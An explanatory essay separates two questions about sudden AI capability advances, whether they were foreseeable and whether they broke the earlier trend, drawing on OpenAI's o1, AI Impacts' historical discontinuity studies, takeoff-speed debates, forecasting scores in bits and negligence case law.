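# Was it predictable, and did it break the trend? Two separate questions about jumps in AI capability

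## Two questions about a sudden advance in AI

A capability jump is a large improvement in what AI systems can do between one system and the next. AI companies, governments and safety researchers all plan around what they expect the next system to be able to do, so a jump tends to start arguments about whether anyone could have predicted it and whether it outpaced earlier progress. People often treat these two questions as one. The language model o1, which the American company OpenAI released on 12 September 2024, is a useful example for separating them.

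OpenAI presented o1 as a fresh start. It dropped the GPT name and numbering of its earlier models because, it wrote, o1 "represents a new level of AI capability", and it was therefore "resetting the counter back to 1" (OpenAI 2024; also quoted in Fortune 2024). Several commentators agreed. The AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge wrote that "a new paradigm is being born". *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, in the more technical newsletter Interconnects, described o1 as looking far closer to closed-loop control, in which a machine checks its results and corrects course, than anything before it in language modelling. The programmer Simon Willison was less enthusiastic, but his *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024) also described the new models as "not as simple as the next step up from GPT-4o", OpenAI's flagship until then.

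Other people wondered mainly why it had taken so long. Researchers already knew that a language model does better on hard questions if the user tells it to work step by step. AI companies were already using reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to make their chatbots follow instructions. In 2022 and 2023, people on AI forums regularly discussed combining the two by rewarding a model when its worked solution to a maths or programming problem came out right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, cites studies from 2021 onwards in which AI systems improved smoothly as researchers let them use more computation on each answer or move. But simple ideas in machine learning can take months of failed attempts before they work at scale, which would explain the delay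 without making the idea any less obvious.

The two reactions are compatible. People who called o1 a break were comparing its results with those of earlier models. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that on one maths exam, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. People who called o1 obvious were talking about what the field knew before September 2024. Similarly, if a town replaces its ferry with a bridge, residents may know the opening date two years ahead, but the time it takes to cross the river still falls from forty minutes to three in a single morning.

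So there are two questions to ask about any sudden advance:

- Could people have seen it coming, given what they knew at the time?
- Did it land well above the point that earlier progress was heading for?

An advance is foreseeable if a competent observer could have given it a substantial probability from the evidence available beforehand. It is a discontinuity if it raises some measure well above the earlier trend. Researchers need dated evidence of what people knew, such as papers, forecasts and leaks, to show that an advance was foreseeable. They need a series of measurements and a defensible way to extrapolate the trend to show that it was a discontinuity. A forecast written in 2022 is not evidence of whether a 2024 score was off the trend, and the trend is only limited evidence of what a well-informed person could have predicted in 2022.

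### The terms

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. The maths exam in OpenAI's announcement was the AIME, a competition paper for very able American high-school students. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. OpenAI reported that the best models already did so well on MATH and GSM8K, two older sets of maths problems, that the scores no longer distinguished between the models. A chart of AI progress therefore often has to switch tests partway along, which makes it harder to say where the trend was heading.

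A capability trend is the path that measurements of capability follow over time, and trend extrapolation means forecasting by continuing a curve through them. ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, provides an example. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) reproduces the scores of successive OpenAI models: 0% for GPT-2 in 2019, 0% for GPT-3 in 2020, 2% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Continuing that line would have put the next model in single figures, but o1-preview, the early version of o1, scored 21%. Four points from one company on one test are a poor basis for any curve, so Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. The step looks more modest on that index. Epoch AI's *o1-preview* gives the model 134 points, against 128 for GPT-4o four months earlier.

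A chain of thought is text in which a language model works through intermediate steps before giving its final answer. It began as a prompting technique, which GZERO Media (2024) described to general readers as instructions for getting earlier models to take a question step by step. A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained, with reinforcement learning, to produce a long chain of thought before every answer. According to *o1 a technical primer*, OpenAI's first reasoning model was o1. Within days of its launch, CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, noted that OpenAI had published little about how the training worked.

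Reasoning models also gave developers a new way to use more computation. Besides using more to train the model, they can use more on each question by letting the chain run longer. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with both, and on the same day it announced that o1 had reached a new level of capability. The two claims are compatible because the new level comes from comparing o1 with GPT-4o, while the smooth curve comes from comparing o1 with itself at different amounts of computation. The new curve need not continue the old one. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI contest, wrote of o1's successor in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results."

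Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, describes it as going "from being a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one", and adds that the criteria for when this has happened are generally ambiguous. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

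### Where the vocabulary comes from

Most of these words come from an argument about takeoff that long predates o1. In late 2008, as Dai and Crowley recount in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that AI systems would eventually start to improve themselves very quickly, an event the participants called "foom". Astral Codex Ten's later summary, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, puts the range he had in mind at a few hours to a few years. Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, with decades of inventions building on one another and no single moment at which it happened. They debated live in 2011, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found, published the exchange as an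 ebook. The 2008 debate was mostly about speed, and it did not treat as separate questions whether the change would come as a surprise and whether it would depart from earlier trends.

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), took over the gradualist side a decade later. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a continuous acceleration spread over many actors was more likely than a breakthrough within a small group. His main reason was that a slightly worse version of a thing is usually easier to build, so somebody will build it earlier. By his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

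The label "slow" was unfortunate. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten, and in Christiano's slow takeoff it would grow about six times as fast as that before the really fast part began. Partly for this reason, people on both sides replaced "slow" and "fast" with "continuous" and "discontinuous". Bostrom's categories describe how long a takeoff lasts, but the new terms describe the shape of the curve, so a takeoff could be continuous and still be over in two years.

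Meanwhile, researchers at AI Impacts searched the history of technology for advances that had jumped ahead of their trends. They measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represented, and concluded that large jumps are rare.

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the matter in blog posts and online chats. Most of that exchange is about whether AI will resemble other technologies, but one of Yudkowsky's points bears directly on the two questions. He held that progress can look gradual in retrospect, once somebody has found the right quantity to plot, even if it didn't look gradual to the people living through it. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while outsiders can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some improvement on a benchmark, and in the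 year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, although the rate of progress is the same.

If that happens, the true curve has no discontinuity, but almost everyone is astonished. Whether the advance would also have been foreseeable depends on whether anybody could have found the right curve from the evidence available beforehand, and has little to do with the curve's shape.

### Definitions that join the two questions

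Much of the confusion comes from the word "expected". AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure substantially above "what would be expected based on extrapolating past progress". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. In this definition, "expected" refers only to the past trend. Observers in the summer of 2024 also knew about the research on longer computation and the rumours of an OpenAI model code-named Strawberry, which turned out to be o1, so their reasonable expectations could differ from the extrapolated trend.

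As a calculation, the definition concerns only trends. But AI Impacts also lists what a discontinuity on the way to AGI "lends itself to", and the list includes "Other very sudden and surprising events". This treats surprise as a consequence of breaking the trend. That may well be right as a generalisation, since people who forecast by continuing curves will miss whatever leaves the curve, but it is an empirical claim about how people forecast that would have to be checked case by case. AI Impacts says that two of the outcomes it lists, a decisive strategic advantage for one party and a single all-important deployment, arguably require a large discontinuity. It leaves open whether surprising events do.

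Writers who expect a gradual takeoff have used a similar definition since about 2019. They call a takeoff continuous if powerful AI arrives roughly in line with what people would have expected by extrapolating from past progress, and no single project gets far ahead of the rest. The trouble is that people may never have done the extrapolation. Between 2014 and late 2018, one family of image generators went from crude black-and-white faces to nearly photographic ones, through many small improvements and growing amounts of computation. That progress was continuous by this definition, but someone who saw the output in 2014 and not again until 2018 would have called it a leap, and would have been describing their own surprise accurately.

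Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind combine the two questions most plainly. They base their safety plan on what they call approximate continuity, the assumption that general AI capabilities "will scale fairly smoothly and predictably" with computation, research effort and data. But a curve can be smooth while its slope is hard to predict, because predictability also depends on who is forecasting and what they know. Shah and colleagues cite a study in which forecasts of broad benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in computation were off by up to 20 percentage points.

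Their plan needs progress to be both smooth and predictable, for different reasons. If capabilities grow smoothly, tests on today's system are some evidence about a slightly stronger one, and researchers can find their mistakes while the consequences are still small. If capabilities are predictable, a company can build defences before it needs them, such as better detection of misuse ahead of a rise in hacking ability. A company that knew a large jump was coming next spring would lose the benefit of smoothness but keep most of the benefit of prediction.

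Approximate continuity also holds only relative to inputs such as research effort, and Shah and colleagues do not assume it over calendar time. They allow that AI systems that automate AI research could cause a sudden leap in capabilities by date, even if capabilities stayed on trend relative to research effort. People inside the company, who can count the experiments and computation, might see such a leap as a continuation of the trend. Outsiders, who see release dates and benchmark scores, could be taken completely by surprise even if the assumption held.

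## What it means to break a trend

AI Impacts sizes a discontinuity in years of earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* contains a small worked example. A measure stood at 600 units when somebody last set a record, and it had been rising by two units a year. Five years later a new development took it to 800. Suppose the old record dates from 1900 and the new one from 1905. The calculation then goes like this:

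1. Fit the past. The line passes through 600 units in 1900 and climbs by two units a year.
2. Find the date at which that line would have reached the new value. It has 200 units to climb, which takes 100 years, so it would have reached 800 in the year 2000.
3. Subtract the actual date. The new record came in 1905, 95 years early, so this is a 95-year discontinuity.

If the measure had been gaining r units a year, the size of the break in years is (new value − old value) / r, minus the years between the two records. If it had been growing by a constant percentage, the first term becomes ln(new value / old value) / g, where g is the yearly growth rate. Growth of a third of a percent a year also adds about two units a year at the 600 mark, and on that curve the same record arrives about 81 years early.

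Because AI Impacts subtracts the elapsed years, it counts no discontinuity when a measure stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress in a day. The new record is exactly on the old trend line, but people used to a century without progress would still be astonished.

AI Impacts calls an advance of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. These cut-offs are for reporting and aren't part of the definition. AI Impacts also describes a 2007 step of a little over five years in the strength of chess programs as a discontinuity.

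AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend. The Eiffel Tower shows why this takes judgment rather than a formula. The tower reached 300 metres in 1889, when the tallest structure ever built was the Washington Monument at 169 metres. If the baseline goes back to the earliest known buildings, the record had been rising by about 1.4 centimetres a year, and the tower was more than 9,000 years early. AI Impacts also tracked the tallest freestanding structure in existence at each date, a record that can drop when a building comes down. With a baseline starting in 1874, that record had been rising by about 2.2 metres a year, and the tower was 54 years early. AI Impacts labelled only the second of these discontinuities robust. The longer record had been almost flat for most of its length, so there was hardly a trend to depart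 from.

### How often trends have broken

AI Impacts spent several years collecting cases. Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported on 37 technological trends, from bridge spans and ship sizes to deaths from syphilis (the project's main page counts 38). Ten events produced a large, robust discontinuity in at least one trend, and five more produced a moderate, robust one. Another 48 events put some measure at least ten years ahead of the best-guess line, but Grace did not find this remarkable because the earlier record was so unclear. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a page the group updated until 2020, also counts individual discontinuities, since one event can disturb several trends. There were 88, of which 20 were robust and 14 both robust and large. The researchers therefore judged that more than three quarters of the calculated discontinuities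 were not robust.

How rare large breaks are under this definition depends on how they are counted. Trends averaged 0.001 large robust discontinuities a year, and about 1.4% of new data points produced one. But 32% of the trends had at least one, and on average 14% of a trend's total progress came from these jumps.

The yearly figure and the data-point figure give very different forecasts for AI. At 0.1% a year, a benchmark that people follow for ten years has about a 1% chance of a large break. At 1.4% per data point, a benchmark with ten record-setting models a year has about a 13% chance every year. The yearly figure seems the better guide for jumps of this size, because frequent measurement divides progress into smaller steps, and a century of progress at AI's recent pace would be a far bigger step than a century of progress in shipbuilding.

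Even the lower figure is probably too high for technology in general. People sent AI Impacts examples because they looked discontinuous, and its researchers also searched online for abrupt graphs, so AI Impacts treats its frequencies as a "loose upper bound". Nuño Sempere, who investigated some of the same history independently, describes the same problem in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. He knew about one of his main cases only because somebody had found it surprising, and he suggests working through a list of branches of engineering instead. Four of the ten events also concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic, so the ten are not independent.

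Grace, however, came to think that large jumps were more common than she had believed. During the search, AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. She had taken the difficulty of finding good cases as a sign that few existed, but her team then came across many where they were not particularly looking.

Some people doubt that any such count bears on AI. In *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter argues that nobody has experience developing AGI and that anyone can find the pattern they want by picking the right technology. That is a fair objection to single analogies, but a weaker one to a collection whose compilers were looking for jumps and still found few. However, the collection includes only two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition. Neither had a substantial discontinuity, and Grace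 says two isn't very many.

### One ship, several verdicts

The largest of these judgments are what to measure, which curve to fit and where to start it. The SS Great Eastern, a passenger ship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel, shows how much they can matter. It was about 211 metres long and, when it launched in 1858, about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat.

AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so its *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) used the Royal Navy's biggest warships as a stand-in. This is reasonable, because the largest ship in the world three years before the Great Eastern, the RMS Persia, was only slightly bigger than the largest warship of the time. The size record for all ships therefore cannot have been rising much faster than the navy's.

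The navy's record grew from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 tons in 1855, on an old measure of cargo capacity, or about 0.43% a year. At that rate, it would have taken about 419 more years to reach the Great Eastern's 22,990 tons, almost six times the 1855 figure. The ship came three years later, so it was 416 years early. AI Impacts got 407 years using displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside. If we instead draw a straight line through the same two warships, which assumes that the record grew by the same number of tons each year, the Great Eastern was nearly 1,800 years early on tonnage.

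But neither a straight line nor an exponential fits the navy's ships well. On AI Impacts' usual assumptions, the tonnage record had eleven discontinuities of more than ten years between 1701 and the 1870s, the largest being 77 years for the iron-hulled HMS Warrior in 1860. A curve that is too low that often may be the wrong curve. AI Impacts found that one divided by the cube of the tonnage fell in roughly a straight line over time. Tonnage itself therefore follows a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply and reaches infinity on a definite date, about 1869 for the navy's ships. On this curve, none of the navy's ships is more than nine years early, and the Great Eastern is 11 years early by tonnage and 13 by displacement.

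Eleven years is the most that this curve allows, though it looks modest. The curve reaches infinite size in 1869, so no ship launched in 1858 could have been more than 11 years early. The hyperbola was also certain to fail soon, since no ship can be infinitely large. On many measures, according to Grace, it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a larger ship. A sensible shipbuilder in 1857 might have expected growth to keep accelerating for a while, but not to infinity. That expectation would put the Great Eastern somewhere between the two answers.

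Sempere measured length and got about 41 years, the time until a longer ship was built in 1899. The same test on gross tonnage gives 43 years, because the record stood until 1901. So the change of measure made little difference, and most of the gap between 41 and 416 comes from comparing the ship with later ships instead of with the earlier trend. Shipbuilding sped up, and later ships surpassed this one about ten times sooner than the exponential implied. Sempere's test is a good way to judge how far ahead of its time the ship was, but nobody could have applied it in 1858.

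Sempere found that the choice of curve also mattered for the time it takes to travel round the Earth. When he extrapolated travel times in a straight line, which would eventually predict negative times, the first cosmonaut's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of trend. When he used the logarithm of the time, so that each halving counts equally, it was 27.5 years ahead.

The choice of baseline also affects whether a jump counts as a break in the trend. When AI Impacts drew one straight line through all the land speed records, it found no discontinuity of more than ten years. When it split the history into several straight stretches, it found four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. A short baseline fits recent conditions better, but a few lucky or unlucky years can skew it more.

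Sparse data can make the calculation almost meaningless. Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, was faster than his first, and it counts as a 1,465-year discontinuity because the trend before it had only two data points. Two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 each come out more than a thousand years ahead of trend, although AI Impacts suspects that it doesn't know about the machines in between. AlexNet, the neural network that did unusually well in an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of trend, but that trend was also based on little data, just two years of contest results.

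Whether a jump breaks a trend can depend on the measure chosen. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was more than 2,000 years ahead of trend for a message of 140 characters, since the alternative was a ship that took over a week. But the cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words. As Grace points out, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

The same choices arise for current AI, where the shape of the curve is most contested. METR, a research organisation, tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and many people read its data as exponential growth. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) instead treats capability as the product of the underlying language model and the reasoning training added to it. Its model also produces a curve like METR's, but in it the gains from reasoning may soon level off, and growth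 stays exponential only if new breakthroughs keep arriving. Two forecasters who agree on every past measurement could therefore disagree about whether the next system breaks the trend. If that system keeps up the recent pace, it is on trend for the forecaster who fitted an exponential and well above trend for the one who expected a plateau.

### Jumps and changes of slope

A measure of capability can jump once and then continue at its old rate, or it can start to rise faster without any jump. Forecasters can still use the old rate as a fair guide after a single jump, but after a change of slope each later system lands further above the old trend line, even if no single step looks remarkable.

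With enough measurements, you can tell a jump from a change in slope by fitting a line to the points after the event and extending it back to the date of the event. If it meets the old line there, only the slope changed. If it is above the old line, there was a jump as well.

In AI Impacts' collection, Grace counted 15 trends with a relatively sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, set an airspeed record in 1956 that was 19 years ahead of trend, and the average growth of the record went from 16 to 129 miles per hour a year. Grace concludes that a discontinuity makes further fast progress much more likely, but she calls this a quick observation that someone should check.

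Part of the pattern may come from the method. Suppose a measure has been rising by one unit a year and its rate suddenly changes to 20 units a year, without any jump. A measurement one year later will be 20 units higher, which is 20 years of progress at the old rate, so AI Impacts' method counts a 19-year discontinuity. AI Impacts also waits for a third point before it treats faster growth as a new trend, so a second fast point can count as a discontinuity too. The method therefore tends to report a sharp bend as a jump when measurements are far apart. Some of the 14 coincidences are surely real, but the figure isn't enough to conclude that jumps cause faster growth.

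Other jumps were followed by long periods without progress. The Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres, broke a record of 13 metres, and within about a century the Egyptians had reached 146.5 metres. Then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Similarly, nobody built a ship larger than the Great Eastern for four decades. In both cases, somebody had spent a great deal on a project that others did not want to repeat.

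For AI, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) provides some evidence of a change of slope. It puts many benchmarks on a common scale and finds that the best models have been gaining about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A forecast made on this scale in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, would have slightly underestimated later progress. A modest increase in slope could explain this, but so could a small jump.

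### Smooth against effort, abrupt by the calendar

All of these calculations measure progress against time. Progress also depends on money, computation and research effort, and plotting it against one of these instead can change whether a jump counts as a break in the trend. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in 1918, fired shells 25 miles high and was 227 years ahead of the trend in altitude. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time, but that nobody had thought it worth building because it had little military use beyond frightening Parisians. If so, the abrupt change in 1918 was in how much somebody would pay for altitude, and a chart of altitude against spending might show nothing unusual.

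Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity measures progress against inputs instead of dates. Shah and colleagues allow sudden improvements if they are rare, if none takes a system from incapable to reliable in one step, and if each is confined to a narrow skill. They require narrowness because a system with one unexpectedly strong skill will probably still fail at complicated plans, held back by its other skills. They also count a sufficiently drastic acceleration relative to inputs as a jump, so a sharp enough increase in slope would violate the assumption.

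Progress can be smooth when plotted against research effort and abrupt when plotted against time. Suppose a laboratory's score on some index rises by ten points each time its total research effort to date doubles. Human researchers double that total every year, so the score rises by ten points a year. Then AI systems take over the research and in one month do seven times as much as the laboratory had done in its history. The total is now eight times as large, which is three doublings, so the score rises by 30 points. This increase is exactly what the trend against effort predicts, but at the earlier rate it would have taken three years.

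Shah and colleagues take a more general version from the economics of growth. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software and I for the effort that goes into improving it. The model is:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here θ is a constant, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out, and λ measures how strongly the growth rate responds to additional effort. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, their effort grows in proportion to their efficiency, so I = cA for some constant c. The growth rate is then θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β).

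If λ is smaller than β, each improvement makes the next one slower. If λ is larger, each improvement makes the next one faster, and A follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, as the navy's tonnage was supposed to do in 1869. The link between effort and efficiency stays the same, so approximate continuity could hold even while progress explodes in calendar time. AI Impacts similarly argues that each step in such a feedback loop would be only a little faster than the one before, so strictly there would be no discontinuity, though from the outside it could look much like one.

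Whether λ is larger than β is uncertain. Shah and colleagues cite Erdil and others (2024), who estimate the ratio of λ to β at 0.83 for computer chess, where the data are best, with a standard error of 0.15. In several other fields of software the middle estimate is above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model overstates the speed of growth by leaving out the computation that experiments need, and understates it by assuming that nobody buys more computers. Even a trend that fits a hyperbola well can run into a limit, as the trend in the navy's ships did after two centuries.

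Whether to plot capability against inputs or calendar time depends on the use. Smoothness relative to inputs is enough for engineers who rely on tests of the current system, but a legislature that takes two years to pass a law needs to know how capability changes over calendar time.

### The measure on which nothing happened

With so many choices available, anyone who dislikes a verdict can look for a measure that shows no jump. Yudkowsky's remark about finding the right quantity to plot afterwards can therefore support either side, because a determined person can make almost any shock look smooth. Researchers have a similar dispute about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow.

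The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was a jump in crossing speed but not in aircraft speed. In 1919 Alcock and Brown crossed in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the record ocean liner and 351 years ahead of the trend in crossing speed. In the airspeed records between 1903 and 1976, AI Impacts found only one discontinuity of more than ten years, the Fairey Delta 2 in 1956. As Grace explains, the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, around the average speed that the fastest liners reached in 1909, but it could not fly 1,600 miles. Aircraft got faster for 16 years without affecting the Atlantic record, and when their range became long enough, all of that progress showed up in crossing times at once.

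The usual reply to the objection is that the measure has to be one that people cared about beforehand. AI Impacts built a similar requirement into its method. It avoided obscure measures constructed to contain a jump, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street around the time her household found a cheap supplier, and measures that concern nobody, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. It applied the same thinking to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned several board games with one method. AI Impacts would take a jump in the ability to play several games with the same system as a reason to expect more jumps in AI only if people had already been putting effort into that ability.

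This reply deals with measures invented after the event, which are also a form of hindsight, but it doesn't settle the case of the transatlantic flight. People cared enough about crossing the Atlantic quickly that the fastest liner held a title and the *Daily Mail* offered a large prize for the first flight. They also cared about airspeed and kept careful records of it. Both measures pass the test but give opposite answers, and the sensible conclusion is that both answers are correct. Progress in crossing the Atlantic was abrupt even though aircraft improved smoothly, and a person planning a shipping line in 1918 needed to know about the crossing.

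The test can also exclude the measure that turns out to matter, because people measure what they already do and a new technology may do something else. AI Impacts leaves out first steps from zero, since the first scooter is always an infinite improvement on no scooters. It argues that an important new ability would also show up in some broader existing measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That is plausible for most inventions, though AI Impacts admits it may not have looked properly at very broad measures. Profit can also lag well behind an ability, and a dangerous ability may never be profitable.

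The If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a related argument in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* It argues that people can often extrapolate a steady line for another year or two, but that it is much harder to know which height on the line corresponds to which event in the world. An engineer in 1910 could have extrapolated the range of aircraft with some confidence. To predict when aircraft would end the ocean liner's speed record, the engineer also had to know that 1,600 miles was the range that mattered. For most tasks that AI might take over, nobody knows the equivalent number.

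People care about some measures more than others, and this seems to affect how many discontinuities a trend has. Grace separated features of a product, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, from other measures. Product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, and the others averaged 0.7. Only three of her measures came close to the overall value of a technology, with its costs taken into account, and none of those had a discontinuity. Three is too few to prove much, and such measures are hard to collect, so jumps in them may go unnoticed. But if the pattern holds, counting only measures of what people ultimately want will give fewer jumps than counting every recorded measure.

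The Great Eastern, then the largest ship in the world, is an extreme case of this. Its size was centuries ahead of the usual curve, but its owners never filled its holds. Its first voyage to America took in $120,000, when the company had expected $700,000. Someone tracking the profits of shipping companies would have recorded the ship as a loss.

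## What it means for an advance to be foreseeable

The Great Eastern was centuries ahead of the trend in ship size, but its size cannot have surprised many people in London. Workers began building the hull on the bank of the Thames in 1854, and for nearly four years anyone who walked past could see that it would be much larger than any existing ship. Brunel's investors knew even earlier, because he had shown them his plans. A shipping expert in 1850 could not have predicted this, because Brunel had not yet designed the ship.

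Whether an advance was foreseeable depends on which people were predicting, on what date and with what information. Nobody can check the claim that "no one could have predicted this" until the speaker specifies all three.

An advance was foreseen if some identifiable person or group predicted it, and expected if most of the relevant people gave it a high probability at the time. Researchers can often settle both questions from old documents, because they concern what people wrote or said. An advance was foreseeable if a competent observer could have predicted it from the evidence available on a stated date, which is a matter of judgment. An advance can be foreseeable even though nobody foresaw it, because nobody worked through the evidence. A lucky guesser can foresee an advance that wasn't foreseeable, and a few specialists can foresee, on good grounds, one that hardly anyone else expects.

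Two people forecasting on the same day can have very different information. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament that included questions about future AI scores on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. In a comment on Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), one participant explained that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

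A forecast also has separate parts: what will happen, when, and how large it will be. In 1985 seismologists at the US Geological Survey predicted, with 95% confidence, that an earthquake of about magnitude 6 would strike near Parkfield, California, before 1993. It struck in September 2004, at magnitude 6.0, so they were right about the event and its size but more than eleven years off on the date. Many arguments about AI mix up these parts, because people who call an advance obvious usually mean that they could have named it, while people who call it a shock usually mean that it came sooner or was bigger than they expected.

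### Surprise, in bits

Surprisal measures how much an event should surprise a forecaster who gave it a probability beforehand. If that probability was p, the surprisal is −log₂ p, and the unit is the bit:

- An event at 50% carries 1 bit, because 50% is one half.
- An event at 10% carries 3.3 bits, because 10 is about 2 to the power 3.3.
- An event at 1% carries 6.6 bits, because 100 is about 2 to the power 6.6.

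One bit is the surprise of guessing a coin toss wrongly, so 6.6 bits is slightly less than the surprise of seven heads in a row.

The logarithm makes the surprisals of independent events add up. Two independent events at 10% each have a joint probability of 1%, and their surprisals of 3.3 bits each add up to 6.6. When two forecasters are compared on the same event, the one with one bit less surprisal gave it twice the probability. Surprisal grows without limit as the forecast probability approaches zero, so someone who declares an event impossible has infinite surprisal if it happens.

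High surprisal on one event doesn't show that a forecaster made a mistake. Someone who gives 10% to each of ten unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen. We can learn much about a forecaster's skill only from the average over many forecasts. Surprisal also depends on how narrowly we describe the event. Almost any forecast gives a tiny probability to a score of exactly 50.3%, so it makes more sense to ask how much probability it gave to a score at least that high.

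### What counts as a prediction

To decide whether somebody foresaw an advance, we need a prediction that they wrote down and dated before it happened, because people who know the outcome tend to misremember how likely they thought it was. The date matters because good forecasters change their minds. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, appeared in April 2025. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), three researchers from the group behind it, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, moved their dates for AGI later over the course of 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved theirs earlier again in 2026.

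The prediction also has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) notes that a forecast is usually valuable only if its target is well specified and can be judged unambiguously. It suggests that most earlier AI forecasts did badly because their targets were as vague as "machine intelligence". Even a forecast of a benchmark score needs rules about which results count. In June 2023 the best score that counted on MATH, a set of maths competition problems, was 69.6%. Weeks later, researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. The forecasting question had ruled out calculators, so the higher score would not have counted, but a forecaster who missed that rule could have been 15 points out without misjudging AI progress.

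A forecast should also include a probability. "AI could win a gold medal by 2025" is compatible with every outcome, so its author can claim credit for a medal without having risked being wrong.

Finally, we have to judge a prediction together with the same author's failures. Suppose one pundit announces every year, with 90% confidence, that AI is about to transform the economy, and is right in the tenth year. Another gives it 10% every year. People will remember the first pundit as a prophet, but each of the nine failures adds a penalty of 3.3 bits, and the total over the decade is about 30 bits. The cautious pundit's total is 4.7 bits, of which 3.3 came from the tenth year.

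This also helps with the objection that somebody always predicted it. If 200 people each publish an independent guess with a 1% chance of coming true, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them is right. So the objection is correct about the word "foreseen", at least when all we know is that someone said it would happen. But some predictions are still worth something, and we can judge them by asking whether anyone had reason to listen to the predictor before the event and whether the predictor's reasons were right.

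Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made the second check possible in 2022 by publishing his reasons along with his forecasts for MATH and MMLU. A year later he found that he had listed most of the improvements that raised the MATH score, but had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data. Someone could have matched his numbers by luck, but probably would not also have identified most of the improvements.

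### How courts decide what people should have seen

Judges have long had to decide what people should have foreseen, and they have worked out some of the details better than writers on AI have.

In the law of negligence, people are generally liable only for harm that a reasonable person in their position would have foreseen. In 1947 two men were left paralysed after minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield. The hospital had kept its glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, and the trial judge found that phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Doctors did not know at the time that this could happen, and a textbook first warned of it in 1951. The men lost their case, Roe v Minister of Health, in the English Court of Appeal in 1954, where Lord Justice Denning wrote, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." A hospital that did the same thing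 after the warning could not have argued that the harm was unforeseeable.

The Wagon Mound cases show how much a finding of foreseeability can depend on the evidence. In 1951 the ship Wagon Mound spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil caught fire while men were welding at a wharf. The wharf's owners sued and lost in 1961, because the trial judge had found that the people in charge of the ship could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire also sued, and they won in 1966 because the evidence in their case showed that a competent ship's engineer would have known there was a small risk of fire. The wharf's owners had little reason to present that evidence, since their own workers had been welding above the oil.

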